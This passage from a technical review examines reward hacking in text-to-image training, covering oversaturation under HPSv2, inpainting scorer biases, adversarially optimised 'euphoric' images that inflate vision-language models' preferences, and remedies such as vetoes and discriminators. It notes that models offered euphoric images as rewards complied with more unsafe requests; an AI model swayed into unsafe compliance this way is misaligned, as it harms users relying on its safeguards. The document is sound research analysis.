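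They compared this with ordinary GRPO training, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP together as the reward in both cases. Ordinary training lowered FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54 and produced exaggerated contrast. With the new weighting, the score was 0.67, so the algorithm can strongly affect how much damage a flawed reward does. On a later version of UniGenBench with short prompts, the new weighting still lowered accuracy on requested styles from 86.2 to 82.3, though ordinary training lowered it further, to 76.3. Accuracy on written text fell from 37.6 to 28.2 under both methods.

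The weighting also treats large score differences as more trustworthy than small ones. This is correct when scoring errors are random, but if the scorer rewards saturation, a very saturated image can outscore the rest of its group by a wide margin. Ordinary GRPO did improve Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and weaker generator, from 0.42 to 0.51 on GenEval, much as HPSv2 helped the smaller Janus-Pro.

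### Opposite pulls in image inpainting

*Follow-Your-Preference++* studies how different scorers affect inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. It uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. The generator makes 16 versions of each missing region, a scorer picks the best and worst, and training makes the best version more likely relative to the worst. The pairs come from the original generator and stay fixed during training, so the scorer never rates the stranger images that the generator might produce as training changes it.

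Images had brighter lighting, busier compositions and more vivid colours when HPSv2 chose the training pairs than when PickScore did. GPT-4 rated all three properties for two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. "Ensemble" means the pairs were chosen by average ranking across nine scorers.

| Generator | Pairs chosen by | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
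| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The gaps are large for BrushNet and about one point or less for FLUX.1 Fill. The table omits the untrained generators, so it doesn't show whether training moved the results in opposite directions from the starting point. However, training BrushNet on PickScore's pairs lowered its average HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, while training on random pairs left it at 27.50, so PickScore's choices did move BrushNet away from what HPSv2 rewards. For FLUX.1 Fill, training on PickScore's pairs raised the HPSv2 score slightly, so the two scorers' effects overlapped there.

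Which scorer worked better depended on the generator. A push towards stronger colour can improve a dull image but spoil one that is already vivid. BrushNet's images were already vivid, and PickScore raised GPT-4's overall rating of its images from 79.4 to 82.7, while HPSv2 raised it only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill produced plainer images, and HPSv2 did slightly better with it, at 84.7 compared with 84.2 for PickScore.

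More training data made the problem with HPSv2 worse. The conference version of *Follow-Your-Preference++* reports that increasing the number of candidates or training samples kept raising the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but GPT-4's ratings fell significantly in the later stages. With FLUX.1-dev, too, several scorers showed an improvement that an outside judge of the images didn't confirm.

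*Follow-Your-Preference++* attributes the difference to the human choices used to train the scorers. GPT-4 rated the images in 1,000 pairs from each training set, and the table shows the average rating of the chosen images minus that of the rejected ones.

| Training set | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 (for HPSv2) | 1.405 | 3.648 | 4.071 |
| Pick-a-Pic (for PickScore) | 0.006 | 0.245 | −0.194 |

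This is a good explanation for HPSv2. The chosen images in its data were brighter and more colourful, so those properties helped predict the choices. It explains PickScore less well. The chosen and rejected images in Pick-a-Pic hardly differ in brightness or colour, which should lead to a weak preference or none, yet PickScore pulled BrushNet clearly towards dim and muted images. The HPSv2 figures also don't show that annotators wanted stronger colour for its own sake. The data include images from both older and newer generators, and the better generators may have produced more colourful images.

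Averaging the scorers' rankings gave results between the two extremes, since one scorer's preference for vivid colour can cancel another's for muted colour. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that most of the scorers share, and the later version of the work found that the ensemble still caused some reward hacking.

### Inferring a scorer's weakness from the drift

The direction of a colour drift is evidence about the scorer. With the same generator and training algorithm, HPSv2 led to oversaturated images and UnifiedReward to dark ones. Instability in the training method alone would not easily explain this difference. The best explanation is that each scorer gives higher scores for a different surface property, which training then exaggerated.

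This is evidence that the scores are sensitive to surface statistics, but not that they ignore content. In the model above, a small correlation between saturation and score is enough to produce a large drift, even if content accounts for most of the score. FLUX.1-dev also kept most of its ability to draw requested objects after training on HPSv2, with its GenEval score falling from 62.9 to 59.3. *MIRA* (2025) tested a reward that measured only brightness, using prompts for black animals. After 50 steps of optimisation with an existing method, one image had become almost entirely white. HPSv2 training did less damage to content, although the KL penalty may have helped to protect it.

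Structural artefacts under Grounding DINO and ORM point to a different weakness. These rewards check for requested objects and agreement with the prompt, and the models trained on them didn't become oversaturated. A detector can recognise a tennis racket with a bent frame or a person with an extra arm without lowering the score for either. The rewards fail to penalise errors in local structure, but they don't favour any particular colour or texture.

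HPSv2 seems to have both weaknesses, since it rewards vivid colour and performed close to chance on the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images. These results are consistent with a scorer that relies more on surface appearance than on whether the parts of an object fit together. But the pairs don't control for colour, so HPSv2 may penalise broken structure somewhat and still have scored vivid flawed images above duller clean ones. Editing only the structure of each image, or retraining the scorer on colour-jittered images, would separate the effects of colour and structure.

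Some drifts change the subject of the images, which brightness and texture can't explain. One example is the rise in sexual images that Abdel Magid and colleagues measured under PickScore. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns of the same risk in fine-tuning and links it to the training data, since Pick-a-Pic users could write any prompt, whereas the makers of HPSv2 cleaned many of their prompts.

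In other cases, the prompt itself asks for a surface property, which makes that property part of the content. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses HPSv3 to train a policy that chooses a generator's sampling settings. One prompt asked for a White House hallway in the style of black-and-white film, and HPSv3 scored a colour image higher than a black-and-white one. The policy also learned to favour attractive images over small but important details in the prompt. Across most settings, its images won more comparisons according to HPSv3 and fewer according to Gemini.

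## Images built pixel by pixel to score highly

A generator trained against a reward model can exaggerate colours or add unrequested people, but it is limited to the kinds of pictures it can make. Adjusting the pixels of a single image directly, without a generator, removes that limit. The reward model may then score the image above almost any other, even though people see only static. Networks that recognise objects very well have the same weakness, so such images do not prove that a reward model ignores content.

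### Why many small changes add up

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose moving any one of them by one brightness step, out of 255, changes a model's score by 0.00001. If every number moves one step in whichever direction raises the score, the total gain is 196,608 × 0.00001, or about 2 points, enough for an 88% predicted chance that a person picks the changed image. If every number instead moves one step in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by √196,608 × 0.00001, or about 0.004 points.

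Ordinary noise can leave a network's answer unchanged, while a chosen pattern of the same strength, which looks equally faint to people, changes it. Real networks aren't linear, so the gains don't add up this neatly, but the linear approximation is reasonable for small changes.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the experiments described below. Researchers call inputs changed in this way adversarial examples. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many tiny effects add up to cause the error.

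### Optimising an image for a model's preference

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) applies the same approach to preferences. It studies "functional wellbeing", the degree to which an AI model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, and takes no position on whether the models feel anything. It tested general-purpose models, so its results don't directly describe PickScore or HPSv2. However, its image experiments used vision-language models from the Qwen family, which HPSv3 also builds on, and its method for inferring preferences closely resembles how developers train a scorer.

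They showed a model two experiences, such as conversations or images, and made it choose. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives the wording: "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such choices the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which assigns each experience a mean utility μ and a spread σ. In its standard form, the probability of choosing A is

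P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with Bradley–Terry, only the difference between the means matters. Unlike a scorer's training data, though, the choices come from the model itself. A utility can predict them perfectly and still bear no relation to what people would choose.

The researchers then optimised 256×256 images to raise this preference, using only forced choices as the signal. The Center for AI Safety calls the results "euphorics", and calls images optimised in the opposite direction "dysphorics". Both kinds look like high-frequency noise to people, but the models described one euphoric image as showing kittens, baby pandas, hearts and smiley faces, another as a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a third as a Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. Their descriptions of dysphoric images mentioned distorted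 faces, blood, worms and digital glitches.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that utility for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B rose from about −2 for the starting noise to about +4.5 for the finished image, higher than for the best natural image. The guide also describes a single ranking of 30 images and 644 written descriptions, in which euphoric images ranked above 97–100% of the descriptions, including those of a cure for cancer and an end to world hunger. Williams states that the paper did not test preferences across media, which conflicts with this account unless the two refer to different experiments.

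### Measures that moved without being optimised

The same guide gives results for several measures that the optimisation didn't use.

| Measure | Comparison | With euphoric images |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated happiness, 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Share of positive experiences in a set of test conversations | 79.3% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the euphoric option, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 25% by chance | 61% |
| Choosing the euphoric option, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 25% by chance | 82% |
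| Choosing the euphoric option, Qwen 3 VL 32B | 25% by chance | 78% |

The last three rows come from a test with four identical-looking options, each leading to a different kind of image: euphoric, good natural, poor natural or dysphoric. The models had to try each option to find out what it led to, then chose freely for the rest of the 100 rounds. Open-ended answers also became more positive in tone, by 0.48. When offered a euphoric image as a reward, models complied with more unsafe requests, though usually by less than five percentage points.

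The Center for AI Safety argues that separate measures would move together like this only if they reflected a shared underlying construct. Richard Ren, the paper's first author, similarly told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the result suggests wellbeing is a robust construct.

The results show that the measures are connected, but a single mistake about what the image shows could explain the connection. If the optimised pixels produce the same internal representation as a photograph of kittens, the model would answer every later question about the image from that representation. It would then choose the image, rate it highly and write about it cheerfully, as it might for real kittens.

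According to the guide, the images caused no meaningful drop on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which rules out general confusion. These tests could still miss a specific mistake about the image, because most of their questions are written ones that a model can answer without it.

Williams's criticisms make the agreement between measures even less impressive. Across 42 models, self-ratings and pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.47. For a typical model, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.47² = 0.22), although the agreement was closer in more capable models. Both questions also presuppose that the model can be happy. This shared wording may prompt it to play a character with feelings, which could explain some of the agreement.

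The paper also reports that linear readouts of the activations in twelve open models predicted choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted to the choices themselves. But as Williams points out, the researchers didn't alter the activations along the directions they had found to check whether the choices changed. A successful readout also wouldn't show what the preference depends on, since it could be picking up pleasant content, attractive colours or a general inclination to answer positively.

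*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) defends this kind of measurement and includes agreement between measures among its tests of whether a model has such a state. Agreement may be good evidence of that, but it can't identify which property of an image produced the state, because warm colours and a representation of kittens could each shift every measure at once.

### What shuffling these images would reveal

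The Center's web page, the guide and Williams's critique mention no test on shuffled or otherwise scrambled copies of the images, although the paper's appendix may contain one. The reported results do rule out the simplest surface explanation, that the models respond only to how noisy an image is. The starting noise, the euphoric images and the dysphoric images all look like noise to people, yet their utilities are far apart.

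A pixel shuffle would suit these images unusually well. Random starting noise has no spatial structure, so shuffling it produces more noise of the same kind and should hardly change its average score. The worry that shuffled images are too strange to score is also weaker when the originals were already strange.

Suppose shuffling lowered the finished image's score from 4.5 to −1.1 and left the starting noise at −2.0. These shuffled scores are invented. The gap between the two images would shrink from 6.5 to 0.9, or 14% of its original size, so the colours alone would account for little of the score gained through optimisation. Other edits could narrow down what accounts for the rest.

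| Edit to the finished image | If the preference survives | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling single pixels | the mixture of colours is enough | the effect needs some spatial pattern |
| Shuffling tiles aligned with the encoder's patches | patterns inside the tiles are enough, wherever they lie | the effect depends on how the tiles are arranged |
| Moving the whole image a few pixels sideways | the pattern tolerates small shifts | the pattern may be tuned to the encoder's patch borders |

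The explanation based on colour is worth testing carefully. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) compared five vision-language models' ratings of photographs with human ratings and found that the models overweighted colourfulness and underweighted sharpness. In one of its two photograph collections, human ratings correlated at −0.02 with colourfulness and 0.60 with sharpness. A readout from the models' last layer was less biased in this way than their answers, so a preference inferred from answers may exaggerate the effect of colour. However, the analysis was exploratory and used ordinary photographs.

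Colourfulness seems unlikely to be the main reason these images score highly. Randomly coloured noise is already very colourful, so an optimiser has little to gain by adding colour. And if many models share the bias, an image that exploits it should work on other models too, but according to the guide, a euphoric image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another. The images could still exploit a particular mixture of colours that only one model scores highly, which shuffling the pixels would detect.

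### A spatial pattern need not be a kitten

If shuffling the pixels removed the preference, the preference would depend on a spatial pattern. That pattern might activate the features the network uses to represent kittens, or it might push the network towards positive answers in general without representing any particular object.

The first possibility is realistic. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues slightly altered images so that vision-language models gave confident answers about the wrong content. They describe the attack as acting only on the models' perception, without compromising their alignment. An image optimised for preference could plausibly work the same way, except that nobody specified kittens as the target.

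The models' descriptions seem to support this explanation, but they don't settle it. A model might mention kittens, hearts, smiley faces and rainbows if something had merely made positive words more likely. The dysphoric descriptions are just as consistent with negative words having become more likely.

Questions with neutral answers would be more informative. An experimenter could ask in separate conversations which side of the picture the baby is on, or how many deer there are. Consistent answers would suggest that the network represents a scene with a layout. They could also cut the image into progressively smaller tiles, shuffle them, and record the model's descriptions and preferences at each size. If the descriptions stopped mentioning kittens but the model still chose the image, the preference would not depend on kittens. If the mentions of kittens and the preference disappeared at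 the same tile size, that would support the object explanation, although one pattern could still cause both independently.

Visual anagrams offer the reverse test because they change the content but keep the pixels. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* uses pictures that look like a dog one way up and a boot when rotated. If a model consistently preferred the dog, the mixture of colours could not explain the preference, because it is identical in both orientations. An optimised image has no second content that people can recognise, so anagrams can test whether a model's preferences follow objects in general, but not why it prefers a particular piece of static.

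### Why neither result would make the preference sound

If an image still scores very highly after its pixels are shuffled, the right colours are enough to earn that score, even when the image depicts nothing. If the score drops, the scorer is sensitive to spatial arrangement, but it doesn't necessarily represent that arrangement correctly. It might be responding to its representation of a kitten when the image contains none, and a scorer that made this mistake would give noise a higher score than a correct picture of the requested scene.

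A model that represented content correctly might not have sensible preferences either. The researchers also optimised written descriptions, which remained readable and mentioned sunlight through leaves, children's laughter and freshly baked bread. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer and, in contrived comparisons, even chose such a text over saving a human life. People can read everything in these texts, and few would endorse the choice. Williams calls the optimised inputs "more like superstimuli" than drugs. A superstimulus exaggerates whatever normally triggers a response, which can be content as well as surface features.

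### Features, bugs and transfer

The dispute over whether such patterns carry information a network can use predates these experiments. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that a network fooled by an adversarial example is responding to genuine information that people don't use. They altered pictures so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat, then labelled each altered picture with the classifier's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The altered pixels must therefore have contained patterns that also occur with cats in ordinary photographs, even though people don't notice them.

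Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. So only some adversarial examples exploit useful features, and checking whether they transfer between models is one way to identify those. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar features, so a pattern that exploits those features should affect several networks.

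By that standard, the euphoric images look more like bugs, because they hardly affect other models. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* similarly concludes that the images exploit patterns of judgement specific to one model. This inference is weaker than it seems, because models differ in how they resize images and divide them into patches. A pattern tuned closely to one encoder could therefore fail on another even if both represent kittens in much the same way. Optimising one image against several models at once would be a better test, since the result would have to rely on something they share.

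### What such an image reveals about a scorer

An optimised image of this kind shows that a model can give a high score to an image in which people recognise nothing. It doesn't show how the model scores ordinary pictures. The earlier toy scorer, which takes the larger of content and surface appeal, illustrated this limit. Adversarial examples show it in real networks, since even accurate object classifiers have them. The existence of such images therefore can't establish whether a scorer mostly follows colour or objects.

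*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) also infers a model's visual utility from its choices, but it starts with common images and edits them systematically. A preference found this way is more likely to affect a model's choices in practice than one found in images that look like static.

These images' high scores don't transfer to other models, which also distinguishes them from the oversaturation that HPSv2 training caused in FLUX.1-dev. Three other scorers failed to reveal that oversaturation. An image that scores highly on only one model should be much easier to catch, since there is no particular reason for it to score highly on another.

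## Whether reducing surface sensitivity reduces hacking

If a scorer's sensitivity to colour and brightness causes hacking, reducing that sensitivity should reduce hacking. A clean test would train two scorers on the same votes, make one less sensitive, train the same generator against each and have people judge the results. The available studies don't include exactly that comparison, though some come close.

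### Random colour changes in the Arena scorer

The most direct attempt to reduce surface sensitivity is in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, an October 2026 paper from Arena, a company whose website collects blind votes between images. The paper's scorer is a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model with a Bradley–Terry output, trained on about five million votes. The training code randomly changes every image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and its hue by up to 9 degrees, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the brightness range. The stated purpose is to make the scorer robust to low-level statistics.

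These random brightness changes are unrelated to the votes, so they make brightness a less reliable guide to them. In a linear regression, the weight on brightness would shrink by the factor V / (V + N), where V is the variance of the brightness difference within pairs and N is the variance added by the random changes. Suppose average brightness is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.10. Changing each image separately by up to 5% gives N ≈ 0.0003 against V = 0.01, so the weight stays at 97% of its original value. Changes of up to 50% would cut it to 23%. A neural network is not a linear regression, but the example suggests that changes of up to 5% do little to reduce a general bias toward bright images.

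The paper's results also give little evidence that reducing surface sensitivity protects against hacking. When the open generator FLUX.2-dev was trained on the Arena scorer alone, the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred each trained model's images to the original model's, based on the best of five checkpoints. All the runs with Ideogram 4, another open generator, also included a reward for correctly written text.

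| Reward | FLUX.2-dev, Arena scorer | FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | Ideogram 4, Arena scorer | Ideogram 4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| With a checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% | 40.1% | 52.4% |
| With a check for unrequested additions too | 64.2% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 53.7% |

With the preference score alone, the Arena scorer did slightly better than PickScore on one generator and worse on the other. A second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked them in the opposite order on FLUX.2-dev (41.7% against 51.7%). The two scorers also differ in size and in the votes they were trained on, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the random changes.

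The paper's main ablations don't isolate them either. They vary how the rewards combine, which models the researchers merge and how many votes the scorer learns from. With the rest of the recipe fixed, training the scorer on the full set of votes instead of 10,000 raised the win rate from 53.7% to 64.2%.

### Checklists and vetoes

The checklist reward measures content more directly. A language model splits each prompt into yes/no questions, 18 on average, and a vision-language model answers them for every image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. If an image has no mug, the question about the mug's colour counts as a "no". The check for unrequested additions works the same way but applies only to prompts that leave little room for invention. It excludes prompts like "a country road in an Impressionist style", where adding flowers is a reasonable choice.

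The researchers then inspected 205 failures of their best model and found two recurring exploits: garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested, and photorealism in place of a requested style, such as storybook illustration. A detector can find garbled text in a single image, but it is harder to decide how much photorealism is too much. For that exploit, the judge compares the trained model's image with the original model's image for the same prompt.

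A detected exploit cancels any positive preference reward. If z is an image's standardised preference score and v is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the algorithm uses

z − v × max(z, 0)

Under the veto, a flagged image with z = 1.5 gets a reward of 0, and one with z = −0.5 keeps −0.5. The generator gets no extra reward just for satisfying the detector. Adding detector compliance as an ordinary reward instead gave a win rate of 52.6% with the Arena scorer, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

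The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them, but they changed which images failed. The model without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the model with them on 234, but only 92 prompts were clear losses for both. Averaging the two models' weights gave the highest win rate, 66.0%.

Neither recurring exploit was oversaturation or excessive brightness. The random colour changes or the checklists may have prevented these, or this scorer may never have strongly favoured them.

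Human votes support the recipe as a whole. FLUX.2-dev's rating on Arena's public leaderboard rose from 1,133 to 1,202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. This was a favourable setting because the scorer was trained on votes from the same website, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Learned rules in AutoRubric-T2I

Kao and colleagues replace the scorer with a weighted list of written rules. A vision-language model receives an image, its prompt and one rule, and the rule's score is the probability that the model answers "yes". The total score is the weighted sum of the rules' scores.

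To find the rules, a model explains the human choice in each of 256 image pairs and turns each explanation into reusable rules. A logistic regression then fits the weights w_j to the choices, and a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values sets those of weak or redundant rules to zero. The model examines pairs that the remaining rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules, and the fit is repeated.

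Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the fit gives a weight of 2 to "all requested objects are present" and 0.5 to "the lighting is attractive". An image that scores 0.9 on the first rule and 0.4 on the second gets 2.0 points, while a prettier but less accurate image that scores 0.5 and 0.9 gets 1.45. A developer can see how much the objects and the lighting each contributed to the total, which a scorer that outputs only a single number doesn't show.

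Kao and colleagues report that their rules outperformed strong reward models at predicting human choices on MMRB2, a reward-model benchmark. Generators trained on the rules also followed prompts better on two benchmarks than generators trained on single-number scorers. This is evidence for judging content explicitly, but the method doesn't remove surface preferences, because the regression keeps any rule that predicts choices, including one about lighting. In the earlier example of the chef's hat and the snowball, the image from the HPSv3-trained generator did well on superficial visual quality and badly on prompt details and structure.

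### Retraining the reward against reference images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, keep the preference scorer but correct it while the generator trains. They train Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and make reference images with a newer generator, Qwen-Image. If the generated images score higher on average than the references, they take this as a sign of hacking and update the last two layers of PickScore's image network so that it scores the references higher.

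Ordinary training raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and training with the correction raised it to 22.78. Human raters preferred the image quality of the corrected version in 70% of comparisons between the two, although their scores would predict an almost even split. Training with a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, raised the score only to 21.84. The correction didn't remove the whole problem, since the corrected version's images were still more aesthetic but somewhat lower in quality than the original generator's.

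This result fits a slightly different explanation from surface sensitivity itself. If annotators only compared images of low to moderate saturation, a scorer could correctly learn that people prefer more saturation within that range, but its data wouldn't show the point at which they stop liking more. A generator can then go past that point. Retraining lowers the scores of the images the generator has started to make, but the scorer is still sensitive to colour in other images.

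Mao and colleagues also tried a reward without any preference scorer. They attached a small classifier to DINOv2, the network from the visual-anagram tests, and left DINOv2 unchanged. The classifier is an adversarial discriminator, meaning that they kept training it to distinguish reference images from the generator's latest output. Its score for the whole image makes up 70% of the reward, and its scores for randomly chosen patches make up the other 30%.

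Raters preferred the resulting images to Stable Diffusion 3's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and to the ordinary PickScore-trained model's for quality in 93.5%. The GenEval score for requested objects rose from 0.61 to 0.69, so content improved too. Some of the gain may come from imitating Qwen-Image, although raters preferred these images to those from ordinary supervised fine-tuning more than 70% of the time.

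With anime pictures as references, the same method made Stable Diffusion 3 generate anime-style images. The reward therefore clearly responds to style, so insensitivity to surface features doesn't explain this success. But the reward favours the look of the references, whereas a scorer that rewards ever more saturation has no natural stopping point.

### Five statistics during preference training

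Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured surface drift directly in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*. They trained four generators of ImageNet categories on ImageReward at three strengths, then computed five statistics on 3,000 images from each resulting model. R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue values, from 0 to 1.

| Statistic | Definition | Effect of blending the image half-and-half with white |
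|---|---|---|
| Brightness | mean of Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Saturation | mean of (largest − smallest of R, G, B) / largest | 0.75 → 0.33 |
| Contrast | standard deviation of Y | halves |
| Colourfulness | √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3 × √(μ_rg² + μ_yb²) | halves |
| Whiteness | mean of the smallest of R, G, B | 0.20 → 0.60 |

For colourfulness, rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B, and σ and μ are their standard deviations and means across the image. The last column is for an orange pixel with RGB values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. It shows why one statistic isn't enough, since whitening an image raises its brightness but lowers its saturation.

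Stronger training on ImageReward repaired some malformed animals and vehicles, but it also made images noticeably brighter and whiter. Beltran-Velez and colleagues then exaggerated the effect of training by multiplying the difference between the trained and original models' predictions at each generation step. This generally gave the highest rewards, but large enough multipliers made the images very bright and white.

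In Xu's audit, ImageReward showed no significant response to lighter skin or surroundings, so the audit gave no reason to expect this drift. But a generator can go further than those edits and replace the whole background with white, which also changes the content by isolating the subject.

The remedy in this study is a training stage before preference training. A linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features learns to separate real photographs from the generator's images. The generator then trains on the classifier's log-odds, which estimate log(q(x)/p(x)), where q(x) is the probability of an image x among real photographs and p(x) is its probability among the generator's images. Training on ImageReward after this stage gave higher HPSv2 scores for a comparable drift in all five statistics. Brightness and whiteness also drifted less as training became stronger.

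Both cases used the same ImageReward model, so drift fell without any change in the scorer's sensitivity. As in the earlier model of saturation, drift depends on the generator as well as the scorer, because it depends on how closely whiteness and score vary together among the generator's images. The evidence of better images is weaker because HPSv2, unlike the five statistics, has surface preferences of its own.

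Beltran-Velez and colleagues ran two ablations that test the classifier's sensitivity. In the first, they trained a classifier from scratch, free to use any pixel pattern. It recognised generated images with 95% accuracy but gave the worst results as a reward. In the second, they penalised the steepness of the reward, meaning how fast it changes when its input changes slightly. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, training collapsed without the steepness penalty and worked well with a small one. With a KL weight of 1, the steepness penalty made the results worse. A less sensitive reward can therefore work under stronger optimisation, but the steepness penalty also dampens responses to content, so the result doesn't show whether lower sensitivity to colour or texture is responsible.

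### Searching only low frequencies

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) leaves both the scorer and the generator unchanged and restricts the search for high scores, which adjusts the noise from which the generator starts. A wavelet transform splits this noise into coarse averages and finer details, and the search changes only the averages. After four levels of splitting, the averages of a 128×128 grid of numbers form an 8×8 grid, which is 256 times smaller. The method tries a batch of candidates, keeps the highest-scoring ones and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them.

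Restricting the search to low frequencies makes it more efficient. With 200 images per prompt, the average HPSv2 score for SDXL rose from 27.34 to 31.45, compared with 30.86 for best-of-n. In an ablation that optimised the aesthetic score, searching only low frequencies gave a score of 6.49, compared with 5.84 for high frequencies and 5.96 for all frequencies.

Ye and colleagues also claim that the restriction guards against reward hacking, because low frequencies carry structure and meaning while adversarial patterns lie in high frequencies. They contrast their method with an existing one that follows the scorer's gradient, which in one example raised an image's PickScore from 21.81 to 25.07 in 30 steps. They report that the existing method filled fine textures with unnatural patterns as optimisation continued. Blocking such patterns is an advantage of the restriction.

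But a limit to low frequencies does not prevent changes in brightness or colour cast, because these are low-frequency too. In a row of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the averages of neighbouring pairs are 0.3 and 0.7, and each pixel differs from its pair's average by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel raises the averages to 0.4 and 0.8 and leaves the differences unchanged. A uniform brightening is therefore the lowest-frequency change an image can undergo.

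The restriction applies only to the starting noise. The generator turns coarse noise into edges and textures as well as layout, so the search can still indirectly alter fine detail in the finished image. The search can probably alter overall colour more easily, since it controls the broad averages of the noise.

The evidence against hacking is a cross-check in which the method optimises one scorer and four others rate the results. The other four scores generally rose too, so an exploit specific to one scorer is unlikely. But the scorers may share a bias towards bright or vivid images, and the same problem arises with the oversaturated FLUX.1-dev images. Measuring the five statistics in the results would be a better check.

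### Where each remedy acts

| Remedy | Acts on | Effect on the preference scorer's surface sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes (Arena) | scorer | probably a small reduction, not tested separately |
| Correcting PickScore against references (Mao and colleagues) | scorer | lower scores for the generator's current exploits |
| Learned rules (Kao and colleagues) | scorer, which they replace | surface rules can remain, with visible weights |
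| Checklists and vetoes (Arena) | reward mix | none |
| Training towards real photographs first (Beltran-Velez and colleagues) | generator | none |
| Low-frequency search (Ye and colleagues) | search | none |

Only the random colour changes are meant to make a preference scorer generally less sensitive to surface features, and they have the least supporting evidence. The better-supported remedies add information about content or limit how far the generator can drift. The artifact reward of Hong and colleagues also changes the reward mix, while Pref-GRPO changes how training uses the scores.

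### The cost of indifference

People choose images partly for their surface appeal, so a scorer that ignores it would predict their choices less accurately. Suppose people's choices follow the earlier toy score 3m + s, with m for content and s for surface appeal. If two images have equal content but differ by one point in surface appeal, 73% of people choose the more attractive one, while the scorer that ignores surface appeal predicts 50%. If the plainer image has slightly better content (0.2 higher in m), only 40% choose it, but the scorer predicts 65% and so ranks the less popular image higher.

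A reward for content can also be exploited. In the Arena experiments, when FLUX.2-dev was trained on the content checklist alone, its images beat the original model's in only 36.6% of comparisons. Either preference score alone did better. The checklist-trained model's images lost detail, and some requested styles and scenery disappeared.

Making a scorer indifferent to colour would also make it worse at judging whether an image matches its prompt. A scorer trained with large random changes of hue couldn't distinguish a red mug from a blue one, and one that ignored saturation couldn't reward a black-and-white picture when the prompt asks for one. A hue shift of 9 degrees leaves red recognisably red. But colour changes mild enough to preserve such distinctions are probably too mild to stop a large drift.

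A developer could instead keep the surface preference but limit its effect, for example by withholding positive reward when an image is much whiter than the original model's image for the same prompt. The Arena detectors already do this for photorealism. The limit would need the same prompt-based exemption, because some users ask for mostly white images, such as a polar bear in a snowstorm.
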